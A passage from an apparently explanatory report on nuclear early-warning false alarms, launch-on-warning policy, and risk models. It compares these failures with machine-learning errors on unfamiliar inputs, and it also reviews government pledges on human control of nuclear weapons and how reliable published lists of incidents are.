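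The claim in Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that Yeltsin came within two minutes of launching an attack seems to come from subtracting eight minutes from ten. Blair said that Russian procedure allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide on a response, and that confusion had lasted for perhaps eight of them. That left two minutes to decide, and without a decision nobody would have ordered a launch when the time ran out.

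The "timeline for a catastrophe" in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, Scientific American, 1997) may also cause confusion. It starts with the Norwegian launch and shows Russian officials deciding minute by minute whether to retaliate. The magazine labelled it an extrapolation from the actual events, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a record of them.

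Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a leading Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger in the alert, "none at all". He doubted that any leader would order a launch because of one missile. Podvig gave the incident three out of ten for danger and said there had been far more serious ones during the Cold War. Even if the leaders had held their conference, he argues, the most they could have done under the standard procedure was issue the preliminary command, which does not launch anything. (Whether Russia would really wait for explosions on its territory before launching is a matter for the next section.)

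Dvorkin had reason to defend the Russian military, but he and Podvig have the better case here. The dramatic accounts are right only if Russia's leaders believed that a lone rocket flying away from the country was the start of a war, at a time when relations with the West were fairly good. Blair himself said that the calm political setting made the incident less dangerous. Chatham House, the London research institute, chose it as a case study because that setting helped show how much the level of tension matters. But Postol told Hoffman that if an alarm could cause this much trouble without a crisis, one could imagine what it would be like during one.

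### Who gained from the story?

Yeltsin had sent the army into the breakaway republic of Chechnya the month before, and the campaign was going badly. The rocket gave him a chance to praise the armed forces. Kommersant called the incident a propaganda counter-offensive and pointed out that it reminded the world of Yeltsin's half-forgotten nuclear briefcase. Kolesnikov also used the incident, telling foreign observers who had written about the army's decline in Chechnya that the army could still track a rocket. Diplomats noticed that Russia was making no official protest to Norway, which it might have done if it had been seriously frightened.

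Litovkin reported a more local motive. The officers affected by a proposal to put the early-warning forces under the commander of Russia's land-based missiles wanted to stop it, and an alarm that reached the president would show him how important they were. Russia made the transfer a few years later anyway.

The politicians' motive for publicity does not prove that they invented the emergency. They could have made use of a real one, and Yeltsin could have exaggerated his own part in an alarm that had frightened the radar crew. The people who described the incident in the West also had little reason to look for a less dramatic version. Pry was about to publish a book, Blair was campaigning to take missiles off high alert, and Roberts brought up the incident in a debate on enlarging NATO.

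### Changes to the notices

EUCOM says that Russia and the United States redesigned their notification procedures after the incident, and Podvig writes that Norway updated its own. Neither source describes the new procedures. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Norway notified Russia before at least one later launch, as it had in 1995.

The 1995 letter covered 27 possible mornings, so even a crew that had read it would not have known which day to expect the rocket. On the day, Norway gave the exact time to ships and air traffic controllers, but nobody seems to have passed it to the radar crew. The letter also left out the rocket's height and size, which would have shown the crew how this launch differed from the previous 606.

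Even a better letter would have been useless if it had stopped at the same desk in Moscow. Norway had no way of knowing that its warning had not been passed on, because it had told the embassies in the letter that no reply was necessary.

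## How does a readiness to launch on warning make a false alarm more dangerous?

A false alarm can lead to a nuclear launch only if leaders are willing to fire before anything has exploded. If Russia's leaders had been unwilling to do so in January 1995, the Norwegian rocket could not have started a war, however long they took to identify it. Launch on warning removes the protection of waiting for explosions because leaders act on sensor reports alone.

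During the Cold War, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead (National Security Archive, 2019). In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Barrett distinguishes the two by how much evidence they require. The Soviet Union had a policy with almost the same name but quite a different meaning.

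| Policy | What leaders wait for |
|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A report from one kind of sensor |
| Launch under attack (American) | Matching reports from satellites and radars |
| Launch from under attack (Soviet) | The first nuclear explosions on their own territory |
| Retaliation after a ride-out | The attack to run its course |

Both American policies can turn a false alarm into a launch, although matching reports make this much less likely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* calls the American term misleading, because nobody can be certain a nuclear attack is under way until a weapon explodes.

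### Why silos put leaders in a hurry

A missile in a silo can escape an attack only if someone launches it, while a submarine can hide and a bomber can take off. By 1970 American officials feared that accurate Soviet warheads would soon threaten the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the arms control delegation, saw three options: build a force able to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or move to submarines. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but that the United States might be forced into it.

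Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, saw a readiness to launch on warning as a deterrent, because Soviet planners would gain little from attacking silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. On 1 October 1979, two days before the Mount Hebo alarm woke Colonel Odom, a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan. Odom wanted the option cancelled because he did not trust the warning system to show that the silos were under attack, and the missiles would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty. The missiles' explosions could also destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

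### Thirty minutes and ten minutes

The Union of Concerned Scientists allows three minutes for satellites to detect a missile and up to four for officers to assess the warning. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would be safely high in the air about seven minutes after the president's decision. The three minutes for commanders to confer and brief the president are an assumption.

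| Step | Minutes used | Left from 30 (ICBM) | Left from 10 (nearby submarine missile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 3 | 27 | 7 |
| Officers assess the warning | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Commanders confer and brief the president | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| The order goes out and the missiles get clear | 7 | 13 | −7 |

For an ICBM attack, the president has about 13 minutes to decide whether to launch, close to the Union's own figure of at most 12. A delay in any other step shortens that time. In two past American false alarms, officers at the warning centre reportedly took eight minutes over their assessment, which would have cut the 13 minutes to nine. Their superiors relieved them of duty. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for the launch order instead of seven, which would leave five for the decision. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, thought that study was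 badly out of date and that crews needed three minutes at most.

For the submarine missile, the steps take 17 minutes, so the warhead would land seven minutes before they were finished, even if the president decided instantly. Faster procedures might recover some of that time. But a 1981 Pentagon study considered a worse case, in which attacks on the command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough.

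The ten minutes did not necessarily apply to the silos, because Soviet submarine missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy them. Most of the Minutemen would probably have survived until the Soviet ICBMs arrived, but the people and communication lines needed for a US launch might not have. A short flight therefore pushes a government to decide on very little evidence or to arrange in advance for someone else to decide. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that launch under attack would need a quick way of transferring the president's authority. It added that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

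Russia has less time than the United States to decide whether to launch on warning. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated how long before impact each side would have confirmation from both satellites and radars. In most cases the United States would have it 20 to 25 minutes ahead, and Russia 15 to 17 minutes or as little as ten. If the last two steps take ten minutes in both countries, American leaders have 10 to 15 minutes to decide and Russian leaders have zero to seven. The United States has more time because its radars are further forward and its submarines can fire from closer to Russia than Russian submarines then came to the United States.

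### From bombers to missiles

When SAC lost contact with its radars in November 1961, General Power could respond without committing to an attack, because his bombers could taxi, or even take off, and still come back. But SAC was already adding missiles, which could not be recalled after launch. That same month Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that 15 minutes' warning was enough to consult the president and launch all the alert bombers, as well as one model of the Atlas missile and a third of another.

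Officials were reluctant to launch missiles on warning. A study for the National Security Council had already expressed doubt that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles in response to a warning system. According to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive an attack.

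The Minuteman missile made a prompt launch much easier. The first were installed in silos during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that all twenty in the first group would eventually be able to launch within thirty seconds. In 1968 SAC's planners called "fire on warning" the best military answer to one kind of submarine attack, though they thought it politically unacceptable. By 1979 the war plan included a version of it.

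In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert but kept the missiles on alert. Only missiles could now respond to an alarm within minutes. They cannot be called back, and American missiles carry no device to destroy them in flight after a mistaken launch. Ending the bomber alert removed one danger, since the other side could not misread a sudden mass take-off that would no longer happen. But a president who doubted a warning had lost the option of sending the bombers up and waiting for better information.

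### Would either side really launch on warning?

Blair thought both countries relied heavily on prompt launch. He had practised it about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, and he said the whole force was geared to that timing. In an article, he quoted General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces in the early 1990s, as saying that planners had built a process that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch".

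American documents show that officials took the option of launch on warning seriously, but are less clear about whether a president would have used it. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, thought it no disadvantage to appear irrational to the Soviets on this point. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning later said that the United States did not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about the American response. Officials had reason to hint at a prompt launch whether or not they intended one, so their hints are weak evidence of what a president would have done.

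Blair argued that launch on warning became central for the Soviet side as its warning system improved. In the late 1970s American intelligence reported that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could launch in about three minutes. But missiles would also need to launch that quickly under a policy of waiting for the first explosions, to get out of their silos before the next ones. The chief Soviet arms negotiator also said in April 1970, four months before the first Soviet warning radars entered service, that new warning systems would let governments empty their silos before an enemy struck.

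Podvig gives nearly the opposite account. In the late 1960s a high-level Soviet commission settled a dispute between missile designers by recommending that the country absorb an attack before retaliating. The government considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force, and Soviet radars would have detected them too late. Soviet planners could also accept heavy losses. In one document, the assumption is that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

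In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards launch from under attack, but the launch order would still have to wait for explosions. For this account, Podvig relies largely on interviews with Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet defence official, and a book on nuclear command by Valery Yarynich. The design of Soviet missiles offers some independent support. The Soviet Union put great effort into building missiles that could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos, which would have been much less useful if it had planned to fire before the first impact.

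Soviet officers also seem to have been slow to believe alarms. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The order did not call for a launch, but the response suggests that the forces did not automatically act on a false message.

However, Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning. In 2006 he was closer to Blair's view, writing that launch on warning in a crisis was "most certainly the primary mission" of the Russian warning system. Podvig probably has better evidence about Soviet procedure in quiet times, and Blair probably has better evidence about American readiness. Neither has shown what Russian leaders would do in a severe crisis.

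The disagreement matters for judging how dangerous past Soviet alarms were. If the General Staff always waited for nuclear explosions before launching, a computer error like that of September 1983 could have led to a launch only if a real explosion, such as one from an accident or a terrorist attack, had happened at about the same time.

### A model of inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and adds the rates of different routes when any one of them is enough.

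The model has three kinds of trigger: a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a lesser alarm that officers can't resolve in time during a crisis, and a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile attack. For each kind, take its yearly rate *r* and multiply it by the probabilities *p* of everything else that has to go wrong. The sum is the yearly rate of mistaken launches, *x*:

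x = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃

The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in *t* years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−xt)

The model represents time pressure as the chance that officers run out of time to resolve a lesser alarm. If they need *y* minutes on average and have *w* minutes, that chance is e^(−w/y). The model's most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes.

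| Minutes available | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 0 | 100% |

Apparent submarine attacks matter so much in the model because leaders often have almost no time to respond to them, whereas they usually have more than ten minutes to respond to an ICBM warning. If both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, the model's median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

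The model uses NORAD's conference counts for 1977 to 1983 as the alarm rates for both countries. In the model, a crisis most likely begins once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. The model draws such inputs at random 10,000 times and gives the spread of results.

| | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly risk | 2% | 1% |
| Median yearly risk | 0.9% | 0.3% |
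| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the wider range is 350 times the lower end. The absence of a mistaken launch so far does little to narrow the range, because a yearly risk of 2 per cent would still leave a 47 per cent chance (0.98³⁷) of getting through 37 years without one.

Much of the result depends on how leaders would behave, and there is almost no evidence about that. Barrett and colleagues use a standard statistical method for events that have never happened. If leaders have faced a serious false alarm *n* times and never launched, the average estimate of their chance of launching next time is 1/(n + 2). For quiet periods, Barrett and colleagues count one serious false alarm, the Norwegian rocket, so the average is one in three. That seems very high for leaders who have no other reason to expect a war.

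It is also doubtful that the alarm reached Yeltsin during the rocket's flight. But leaving the incident out would raise the estimate to one in two, because this is the model's only example of restraint.

The same method gives the chance that a threat assessment conference develops into one involving the president. The two countries together would have held about 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year, or 63 in 37 years. With average values, the yearly rate of mistaken launches in quiet times is roughly:

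1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009

Halving the number of conferences nearly doubles the second fraction, so the answer hardly changes. This part of the estimate depends mostly on how many years have passed without a launch, and very little on how often the alarms went off. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in the full model, where cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the risk by less than expected.

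The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Russia waits for explosions before launching, as Podvig believes, most of the Russian share of the risk disappears. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk of war, and its strongest result is that leaders need more time.

### Taking missiles off alert

The simplest way to give leaders more time is to make a quick launch impossible. In 2012, a group chaired by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, proposed that launching should take 24 to 72 hours. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to take its silo missiles off alert without waiting for Russia, and to remove quick-launch options from its war plans. It argues that submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate. Missiles off alert would also be safe from a hacker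 who sent a false launch command.

Critics of storing warheads apart from missiles worry most about what would happen in a crisis. Suppose both countries have done this, and when tension rises, one starts putting its warheads back as a precaution. The other notices and does the same, knowing that whoever finishes first could attack while the other's missiles are still useless. Each now has a new reason to hurry, and perhaps to strike. Removing quick-launch options from the plans, as the Union of Concerned Scientists proposes, would help only if leaders kept to the change when they were most afraid.

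Podvig shares this worry about measures that the other side can see and verify. He also rejects the compromise of keeping only about 500 warheads on alert in each country. His calculations suggest that fewer Russian missiles would then survive a first strike than in 2005, so Russia would have at least as much reason to launch on warning.

He would have each country secretly take its missiles off alert and put them back from time to time. A missile that can't launch quickly is safe from a mistaken order even if no one else knows it is off alert. An attacker couldn't tell when the missiles were off alert, so it would have to assume they were ready. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the risk would fall by about half if both countries did this half the time.

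Podvig's proposal is clever, but it depends on each country keeping its alert status secret. If one country learned to detect the other's status first, it would know when to attack. Podvig accepts that the proposal also offers the other side no reassurance. Governments could restore the alert whenever they chose, and they would probably do so in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. The proposal could therefore remove much of the risk in quiet times but might do little in a crisis.

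A promise not to launch on warning would be easier to make. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together and stop rehearsing it. Dvorkin, a retired general, objected to the policy even though he saw no danger in the 1995 alert. But Podvig points out that a promise leaves the ability to launch in place, and a leader could break the promise within minutes if he believed a warning.

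### Policy by 2026

Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a launch. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that this clearly permits launch on warning, though he doubts it is the preferred option. The geography that led the Soviet Union to wait for explosions before retaliating has not changed.

The National Security Archive wrote in 2019 that successive US administrations had kept the prompt-launch policy, including those of George W. Bush and Barack Obama, who had both criticised it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, nearly all of the 450 American silo missiles were on high alert in about 2016. Both sources are too old to show whether the policy was unchanged in 2026.

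Ten years ago, China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, but its military had begun to argue for putting some on alert and building a warning system. That description is a poor guide to Chinese policy in 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new, and the radar at Thule produced its first one within a week of starting operation.

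## Do these failures resemble the errors of machine-learning systems on unfamiliar inputs?

Thule's computer raised its first false alarm because it received an input its designers had not planned for. Machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples instead of following rules that engineers write, can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how models handle uncertainty, defines an out-of-distribution input as one that differs significantly from the training data, such as a kind of object that the training data did not include.

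Suppose engineers train a classifier on thousands of radar echoes, each labelled "missile" or "satellite", and then show it the moon. It has no third answer, so it must pick one of the two. Many classifiers give each label a score and turn the scores into probabilities. If *m* is the score for "missile" and *s* the score for "satellite", then:

P(missile) = eᵐ ÷ (eᵐ + eˢ)

A real missile might score 6 for "missile" and 2 for "satellite", which gives a 98 per cent probability that it is a missile. The moon might resemble neither and score −6 and −10. It would also get a 98 per cent probability of being a missile, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 4 in both cases. The probability can therefore be high even when neither label fits. Adding a third label, "something else", would help only if the engineers had suitable examples to train on.

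### The cases compared

| Case | What designers or officers assumed | What arrived | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Every echo belongs to the latest pulse | An echo 69 pulses late | New kind of input |
| Satellites, 1960–61 | A fast object that crosses both beams is a missile | Satellites and fragments | New kind of input |
| Satellites, October 1962 | The crew can recognise a passing satellite | Satellites, with no notice at Moorestown | Known kind, missing context |
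| Relay failure, 1961 | Duplicate lines fail independently | Nothing | Broken channel |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Strong noise at all three sites is jamming | Radio noise from the sun | Swamped channel, missing context |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A large rocket with these stages is a missile | A research rocket | Known kind, missing context |

The moon fits the comparison best, although Thule's computer did better than the two-label classifier. It raised the alarm level but predicted no impacts.

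The early satellites are a better example of a shift over time than the moon, which had always been there. When the Air Force revived the BMEWS project after Sputnik, there was almost nothing in orbit that could be mistaken for a missile, but by 1961 there were satellites that could be.

Researchers also distinguish near from far out-of-distribution inputs. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes near inputs as similar to the training data but from classes the model hasn't seen, and far inputs as substantially different in content. A satellite is a near case because it moves at nearly the same speed as a missile. The moon should have been a far case, but it looked like a near one because the computer had discarded the echo's true delay, which would have distinguished the moon from any missile.

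The solar storm fits the comparison less well because, as far as anyone knows, the radars did not misclassify anything. Officers made the mistaken inference, and NORAD's solar forecasters corrected it.

In 1961, SAC's officers were wrong about where their telephone lines ran. There was no input to misclassify, and training on radar echoes would not have corrected their mistake. Barrett's paper for RAND makes the related point that requiring satellites and radars to agree can't prevent a false alarm that starts outside both.

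The Norwegian rocket fits the comparison badly for a different reason. The radar correctly measured a large rocket, but the crew did not have the letter from Oslo about the launch. A model trained on Andøya's 606 earlier rockets might well have correctly flagged this one as unusual. But according to Devyanin, the designer of the nuclear briefcase, the Russian crew had already reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and recognising that it was unfamiliar did not tell anyone whether it was dangerous.

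### Rules that engineers could read

BMEWS followed explicit rules, so once engineers knew the moon had caused the alarm, they could find the rule at fault. They reportedly had a fix within weeks.

A learned model's rules are spread across many numerical parameters, so engineers may not be able to find the cause of an error by inspecting them. They could retrain the model on echoes from the moon and check that the alarm stopped, but it would be much harder to establish what the model had learned. It might now ignore strong, steady echoes near the horizon, including some from missiles.

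This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Two days after the Mount Hebo alarm of 1979, investigators were still unsure what the radar had detected, even though the system ran ordinary software. After the first alarm of June 1980, NORAD put its computers back into the faulty configuration and waited for the error to recur. It eventually found that a chip had inserted stray 2s, but that doesn't quite account for a display of 9,000 missiles at one command post on 28 May.

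The shortage of training data is probably the more serious problem. Missile tests supply plenty of examples of one or a few missiles in flight, but nobody has recorded a mass nuclear attack. Engineers would have to simulate one, and the model would then learn their assumptions about what an attack looks like. A real attack might differ from the simulations and so be out-of-distribution. A system that dismissed all unfamiliar inputs could therefore miss a real attack, while one that treated them all as hostile would have classified the 1960 moonrise as an attack.

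### How well do models detect unfamiliar inputs?

The obvious remedy is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a person. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 such detectors, all of which engineers can add to a finished model. It tested them on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, that had the same design but different training. The eight sets of unfamiliar images ranged from images similar to the training data to extreme and artificial ones.

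In the study, a model's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well detectors could flag unfamiliar ones. If the same is true of radar data, a contractor could show that a model identifies test missiles almost perfectly and still know little about how it would respond to a moonrise. Modern models also often make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, according to the study.

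*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods of predicting how well a model will perform on a new kind of data. It covers 29 datasets and supplies 1,444 ready-made models for testing the methods. Some methods rely on the model's own confidence, and others on whether several models agree. Most did well when researchers had artificially corrupted the data, but they generally failed when the data had changed naturally.

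The BMEWS requirements had much the same weakness, since they covered only the disturbances that the Air Force had thought of.

Good scores can also mislead when unfamiliar inputs are rare. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. A coin toss would score 50 per cent. But suppose a radar tracks 10,000 routine objects a day and meets something truly new once a month. A detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of routine objects would produce:

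10,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 3,000 false flags a month

The one flag that matters would be hard to find among the false ones, so *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Operators could lose confidence in a detector that raises many false flags, as they did in one type of DEW Line radar.

### Would machine learning have stopped these alarms?

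*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways machine learning might reduce false alarms. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

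The first idea could have helped with the satellites, since a good estimate of speed and altitude separates most of them from missiles. It would have helped little with the Norwegian rocket, whose stages moved like a Trident's. An infrared comparison might not have helped either, because a large solid-fuel research rocket probably has a flame much like a missile's. A system that combined many sources could have helped a great deal in 1995, but only if someone had given it Norway's letter.

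Agahi similarly objects that AI may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Her example of AI going wrong is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. This example is weaker because Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike.

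Other writers connect the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 with AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes the alarm, although the Soviet software was almost certainly ordinary hand-written code. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) is filed under that entry. Arab News draws a lesson for military AI from the same alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worries that an AI system could convincingly report a non-existent attack through a process nobody can observe.

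### Podvig's doubts

Podvig doubts that AI changes the problem much. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he reconstructs what people did when the faulty chip put false numbers on their screens.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first number appeared, SAC ordered its alert crews to start their engines. At 2:28 NORAD announced that no sensor had detected anything, and at 2:40 it assessed the data as false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater said this was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous. On 6 June the false numbers came back, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC ended that alert 13 minutes after the duty officers had closed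 their own conference.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but their checklists gave a lot of weight to the display. He thinks the design of the network and the assumptions behind the procedures matter more than the age of the technology. The chip could cause an alarm only because NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. Officers who assume that an attack could come at any minute will write that assumption into their checklists.

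This seems right about 1980, but Podvig raises a possibility that counts against his conclusion. If the false numbers had been a sophisticated AI's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the AI produced it. In 1980, NORAD was able to compare the display with what the sensors had detected within three minutes. A learned model that merged all the sensor data into one assessment could make that comparison much harder. So the technology does matter, though designers could reduce the danger by keeping the original data available to the officers.

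Even then, officers would have to be willing to overrule the model. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. He considers human control of launch necessary but not enough, partly because AI could distort the information leaders use to decide.

### What governments have promised

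All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements up to July 2026, and the differences in their wording matter for early warning.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording leaves governments free to automate everything before that decision. If an AI system reported a false attack and a president believed it, a human would still have made the decision. India used similarly narrow language on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

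The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, when they promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably covers early warning, and the Trump administration repeated the word in May 2026. Even this wording allows AI in the warning system as long as a human is involved somewhere, which is not very reassuring after the false alarms of June 1980. Russia told the treaty's 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role", but it has opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

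On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) into nuclear command systems. The resolution demanded human control and oversight. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes that every other nuclear-armed state either abstained or also voted against it.

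Three of those governments had voted against a principle they had already endorsed. They may have objected more to the UN's role than to human control. When the United States explained its opposition to a companion resolution on military AI, it said it would reject any UN effort to assert control over the technology.

In September 2026 a Chinese scholar, Tianjiao Jiang, called for the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the phrase to justify different degrees of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government had endorsed the proposals. That July, the Arms Control Association had found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

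Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026). The text printed in Kommersant's *Путин, Си и Трамп сделали совместное заявление по итогам встречи в Шэньчжэне* (2026) also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but doesn't mention AI or early warning.

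## How far can published lists of nuclear false alarms be trusted?

Most people learn about nuclear false alarms from published lists, and whoever keeps a list decides what belongs on it. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes the Soviet alarm of September 1983, although the software was almost certainly written by hand rather than trained on data. Several organisations publish such lists, but the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, given where the entries come from.

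### Who compiled the lists?

Phillips published *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* in 1997 and revised it in 2002. He was a physician who wrote that he would spend the rest of his life working to abolish nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's chronology is the same list on another website, so it isn't independent confirmation of anything Phillips wrote.

Phillips names four principal sources, all of them books or journals. Where they disagreed he followed Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, because Sagan gave references for every incident. Much of the list is therefore roughly as good as Sagan's work with logbooks and interviews, apart from slips in copying. (Phillips sends the Titan missile of 26 October 1962 towards the South Pacific instead of the South Atlantic.)

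Phillips also added a note to his entry on the blackout of November 1961, long after writing it. A reader who said he had been a technician at Plattsburgh told him that the alert first reached the base as an order to fly straight to the targets and bomb, and that a correction arrived before any bomber took off. Phillips doesn't name the reader or cite a document. In Fryklund's account, General Power ordered the bombers only as far as the runways. Phillips labels the note clearly, but someone copying the entry could easily leave out the label.

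The Union of Concerned Scientists published *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* in April 2015 to support its campaign to take missiles off alert. The paper cites a government audit for June 1980 and quotes a declassified State Department letter for November 1979, but it cites only Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* for the moon alarm, the 1961 blackout and the Norwegian rocket. It states as fact that in 1995 Yeltsin retrieved launch codes and Russian forces went on full alert, without mentioning that anyone disputes this.

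Chatham House's report *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) has 13 cases, including several crises in which no sensor gave a false warning. It cites declassified documents, testimony and interviews, as well as earlier research by Phillips, Sagan, Schlosser and the journalist David Hoffman. Schlosser also reviewed the text. Agreement between the report and the Union's fact sheet may therefore not be independent confirmation, because both may rely on Schlosser.

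Podvig's 2025 working paper is the most independent of the four, because it uses Russian memoirs, semi-official histories and his own interviews. But it depends on Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, for what Petrov was thinking in 1983. It also cites a single book, published in 2003, for both the training-data alarm of January 1978 and a similar alarm in March 1979, when a computer processed an American missile's path, meant for calibration, as a real one.

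Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. That seems a little optimistic, because it assumes someone who knew about each incident was willing and allowed to write about it.

### How the moon became a thousand missiles

The moon alarm of 5 October 1960 is a good test of how stories change, because we can compare the retellings with two official histories, one by Ray and one by Wainstein and colleagues.

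Many of the later details come from popular accounts. A Danish peace website, Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, reprints a passage from a book by Marc Ian Barasch, which it dates to 1973. Never Was (*That Was Too Close… Five Times Nuclear War Didn’t Break Out*, 2020) and Commonplace Facts have also published lively retellings online.

| Detail | Earliest of these accounts | Official histories |
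|---|---|---|
| Slemon asks where Khrushchev is | Amerikai Magyar Szó, November 1961 | Not mentioned |
| One ICBM | Fryklund, April 1962 | No number |
| More than a hundred objects | Time, on a television re-creation | No number |
| Missiles fuelled, aircraft scrambled | Barasch, dated 1973 | Not mentioned |
| Dozens of missiles, "maximum alert level" | Union of Concerned Scientists, April 2015 | Alarm level five, no number |
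| 99.9 per cent certainty | Wright, October 2015 | Not mentioned |
| Nearly a thousand missiles | Commonplace Facts | No number |

The reported number of missiles did not grow steadily over time, since the television version had a hundred and the Union wrote "dozens" decades later. None of these numbers reliably shows what officers thought was coming.

The phrase "maximum alert level" probably comes from the BMEWS alarm level of five. Most readers will take it for a measure of how ready the forces were, but on the DEFCON scale of readiness, five is the ordinary peacetime state.

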